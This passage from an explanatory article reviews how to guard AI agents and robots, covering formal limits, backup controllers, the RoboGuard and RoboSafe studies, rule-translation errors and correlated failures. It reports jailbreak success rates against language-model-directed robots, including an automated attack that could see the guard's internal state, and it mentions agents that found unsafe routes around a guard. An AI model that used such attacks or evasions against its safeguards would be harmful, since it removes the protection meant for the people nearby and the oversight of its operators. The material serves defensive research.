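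A pause by one company has limited effect while its competitors continue, and both OpenAI and Google released new models in November. Amodei wants legislation to address this. Ortutay reports that one of Amodei's proposals would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. Regulators would then need to measure whether a filter was good enough, and to include the traffic that never reaches it.

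## Can one system use both, and which should have the final say?

A system can use both kinds of guard, and the formally specified guard should have the final say on any rule that engineers can state exactly. A learned classifier can add restrictions, but it shouldn't be able to lift any that the formal guard imposes, because an attacker who fooled the classifier could then get past both.

Designers combine the two in three main ways. In each, the formal part contains some of the learned part's failures but not others.

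| Arrangement | What it guarantees | Failures the formal part contains | Failures it does not contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter inside hard limits | No action crosses the limits | A miss that would cross a limit | Harm within the limits, and needless blocks |
| Learned monitor that triggers a verified backup | Safety, if the alarm comes while the backup can still recover | Bad commands after the switch | A missed or late alarm |
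| Language model that writes a rule for code to enforce | No action breaks the rule as written | Later attempts to talk the system out of the rule | A wrong or missing rule |

Suppose a payment assistant has a classifier that looks for signs of fraud, and code that limits transfers to $500 per recipient per day. If the classifier misses a fraudulent request for $5,000, the code still blocks it, but a missed request for $400 goes through. The code also can't help an honest customer whose payment the classifier blocks.

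The backup arrangement resembles Neural Simplex, except that a trained network decides when to switch. A false alarm reduces performance somewhat, but if the network fails to raise an alarm when it should, the system doesn't switch to a working backup.

### How long may the controller keep control?

In June 2026, researchers proposed recovery-deadline certificates to deal with late alarms. The certificates use statistics to determine how long the learned controller may keep control, but rely on a verified backstop for safety.

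A simple version might guard a drone whose learned controller usually steers it back on course after a gust. Engineers time 99 such recoveries and find that the 95th fastest took two seconds. By the reasoning behind conformal calibration, the next recovery from a similar gust has at most a 5% chance of taking longer, so the guard gives the controller two seconds before handing over to the backup. At any time, a verified backstop takes over immediately if the next command would carry the drone out of the recoverable region.

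If the weather changes and two seconds is no longer right, the guard may interrupt too early or wait too long for a controller that won't recover. Either way, the drone flies less well but stays in the recoverable region. Without the backstop, safety would depend on the new gusts resembling the old ones.

A backup controller must also act in time. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), existing design methods for backup controllers guarantee only that the system will recover eventually, and only from a small region. The paper's method designs the backup to recover in time and from as large a region as possible. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots working at the limits of their performance. The robot's usual controller runs unfiltered as long as the robot can still switch to a certified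 recovery mode, so engineers need an accurate model only of the recovery mode.

### Robots that take instructions

Robots directed by language models are a good test of rules that a model writes, because the same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is nearby. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) enforced temporal-logic constraints on such robots. But somebody usually has to list the constraints in advance for methods of this kind, as Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Their system, RoboGuard, writes the constraints as the robot explores:

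1. A designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and describes the robot's commands.
2. The robot builds a map of the places it can reach and the objects in them.
3. A separate language model, which never sees the user's messages, applies the rules to the map. If a person is standing in region 2, it might write G(not goto(region 2)), meaning "never go to region 2".
4. A program turns the constraints into an automaton and runs the robot's plan through it. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program substitutes one that doesn't.

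Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot always gets a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. They then tried to make a simulated robot do seven harmful things, such as blocking an emergency exit or finding a weapon, with 210 trials per attack.

| Attack | Harmful plans carried out, no guard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
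| Automated jailbreak (RoboPAIR) | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with a view of the guard's internal state | Not measured | 5.2% |

The proof remained valid in every failure because the program enforced the constraints it had. In each case, the language model had left out a constraint, for instance by treating a hammer only as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from working through the rules step by step, attack success in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

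On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the guard was off and with none when it was on. The true success rate with the guard on could still be as high as about 8%. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, but ten is too few to rule out a false-block rate of 20%.

RoboGuard can add constraints during a task. When a robot that had been told to ram a person found that person, the guard added a constraint and stopped the robot. However, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) criticises RoboGuard for filtering plans before the robot acts instead of supervising the movement and providing for recovery. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where speed and momentum matter, and that the guard needs an accurate map. A control barrier function could handle the momentum, but it would also need the person's location.

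*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a later guard for simulated household robots. Before each action, a model that can interpret images writes short tests, and a Python program runs them. For example, the robot may turn on a microwave that contains food but not one that contains a fork. The guard can also insert a missing step, such as turning off a stove within two steps of turning it on.

| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
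|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Handwritten AgentSpec rules | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe, a model that judges each action | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

AgentSpec reported that its rules stopped every hazardous household instruction. The rules probably did so much worse here because they matched these hazards less closely. ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many hazards as RoboSafe, but it also stopped most of the useful work.

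RoboSafe's code provides less assurance than RoboGuard's, because the same model describes the scene and writes the test. If the model overlooks the fork, the program runs a sensible test on a false description. The robot also still failed to produce a safe plan for most long tasks, although the share for which it succeeded rose from 10% to 37%.

### Errors in the rule

A mistranslated rule can be harder to notice than a bad plan, because it may look correct and the code will enforce it every time. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents and checked all 450 resulting formulas by hand. About a quarter were wrong. GPT 5.2, the most accurate model on a first attempt, got 83% right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 75%. Newer models may do better.

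One requirement allowed operators to override an automatic mode manually, except under two special conditions. A typical wrong formula was

G((automatic and not condition 1 and not condition 2) → X override permitted).

It permits the override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid the override when one of them does. An "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the formula stays true while the system breaks the requirement. The missing part is

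G((condition 1 or condition 2) → not override permitted).

Automatic checks catch only some errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a smaller model to translate requirements and used a program to reject formulas that were contradictory or always true. The program passed 86% of the formulas, but only 28% meant the same as the reference versions. The faulty override formula would pass such a check, since it is neither contradictory nor always true.

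A model can also write rules that are too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model turn the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study into rules for code to enforce. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret this as wider coverage than Hong's handwritten checks had. But they replayed recorded runs, so the agent couldn't respond to a block. The two rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing a record, which it might have done if asked. So the test can't distinguish good coverage from over-blocking. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off a guard that is too strict.

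People can correct some of these errors before the code enforces anything. For *Soteria* (2026), a language model drafted the rules, and the researchers then went through the policy clause by clause and wrote the missing rules by hand. The resulting agents broke none of the formal rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives. But checking that every clause has a rule doesn't show that each rule is right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules on scenarios that other people have written. One scenario with an override during a special condition would have exposed the faulty formula.

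### When do two guards fail together?

Suppose two guards check for the same violations and each misses 1%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If guards A and B each miss 1% of violations and their errors are independent, B misses 1% of what A missed, so 0.01% of violations get past both. If the guards share a blind spot, B could miss everything A missed, so 1% would get past both, no better than one guard. If B misses 30% of what A missed, 0.3% get past both, which is 30 times the rate for independent errors.

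Two guards are more likely to make independent errors when they use different evidence. Code that checks a payment against a cap doesn't read the message requesting the payment, so wording that gets past a classifier has no effect on the code. This is the best reason to combine a learned filter with a formal guard instead of adding a second learned filter.

Two language models that read the same text are more likely to fail together. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, four of the six models got the override requirement wrong in all five attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had the average 25% chance of error, a given model would have failed all five times only about 0.1% of the time. Asking another model to check the formula might therefore not have helped.

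*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a system with one model to plan, another to add safety checks and a third to evaluate the result. The safety model works separately from the planner's context, which helps if an attacker has corrupted that context, but not if all three models make the same mistake about a hazard. Code that enforces a model's rule repeats any mistake the model made, so it adds no independent check.

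Even if two filters make independent errors and rarely miss the same ordinary violation, an attacker can keep searching for a disguise that gets one past both. Developers should therefore measure how often both filters fail together during red-teaming too.

Errors can cluster within a single run too. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that each step an agent takes builds on its earlier output, so one mistake tends to lead to others. If an agent errs in 1% of steps, 18% of its 20-step runs contain an error when the errors are independent, but as few as 1% do when the errors all fall in the same runs. A developer therefore can't work out the reliability of whole runs from the average error rate per step alone.

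### Does every agent need several layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that one layer can never be enough. Their position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, gives the example of a care robot that must visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest:

- Before the robot sets off, a check on the plan can reject a visit during rest hours.
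- Once the robot has sensed its surroundings, a check on the situation can rule out a room that staff have closed, or lower the speed limit in a dim corridor.
- While the robot moves, a check on each command can stop it when a resident steps into its path.

No check on the plan could have accounted for the resident, so the robot needs checks at all three stages. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that it needs three separately certified layers. That doesn't quite follow, since one well-built component could run all three checks. They reply that such a component would have recreated the three stages internally, which makes their claim nearly true by definition. The movement layer may also have little to check in a software agent without a body.

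Each of these three layers handles a different hazard, and nothing behind it catches what it misses. If each layer fails in 1% of runs, the system could fail in up to 3%. Shared failures lower this total, because if all three layers always fail in the same runs, the system fails in only 1% of them.

Extra layers have drawbacks. Checks take time, so Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that can plan more slowly than the checks run. Developers would also have to re-estimate each layer's reliability after changing the language model, whereas a Simplex proof remains valid after any change to the untrusted controller. Each layer is also another component that a wrong setting can disable, as happened with Anthropic's filters.

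Bensalem and colleagues concede that their guarantees don't cover whether an agent gets useful work done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak. Hong's agents and Soteria's did better with guards than without, so a guard's effect on useful work seems to depend on whether a blocked agent has a good alternative.

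### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems have a harmless fallback. A diving aircraft can climb, and a chatbot can stay silent. But a car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind, and if an agent has cancelled a customer's flight, a guard that blocks the new booking leaves the customer without one. In such cases the final guard should compare the available actions, including stopping, and choose the least dangerous. The car, for example, might slow down in its lane and pull over when there is a gap.

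The choice is hardest when the system has already broken its rule. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied a language-model agent that had to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power network. Recovery took several actions, so every early action left the network overloaded. They compared three kinds of guard in 21 runs:

| The guard allows an action if | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|
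| It ends every overload at once | 0 |
| The total overload doesn't grow beyond a set margin | 9 at best |
| It overloads no new line and makes no overloaded line noticeably worse | 21 |

The strictest guard made recovery impossible because it allowed only a single action that would fix everything. The guard that used total overload could allow an action that made one line much worse. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, an action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total but nearly doubles the overload on one line. The agent could also get stuck after an action that lowered the total.

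On a wider set of 120 runs the gap was smaller. The guard that checked each line recovered in all 120, and one that used the total recovered in 96. Zhou and colleagues tested only situations from which recovery was possible, and their simulator predicted each action's effects exactly. Their guard also lets each overload grow by about 5% per step, so an overload could grow by 48% over eight steps. An operator would need to know that the lines could withstand this.

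A formal guard can therefore keep the final say in an emergency, but it needs a rule written for that case, because "enter only safe states" is the right rule when the system is already safe but can be wrong when the system is in an unsafe state.

For transactions, designers can often avoid the problem by changing the order of the steps. An agent that reserves a new seat before cancelling the old one can stop between the two steps without stranding the passenger. If the airline doesn't allow this, the guard should check the whole exchange before the cancellation, while blocking is still harmless.

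Undoing a task isn't a complete fallback. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't reverse what it has already done in the world. The restored agent may have no record of a payment and pay again, so the paper recommends keeping a log of actions that survives the reset and limiting the number of recovery attempts. When the agent reaches that limit, a person can take over, but the guard must still hold the transaction safely until someone responds.
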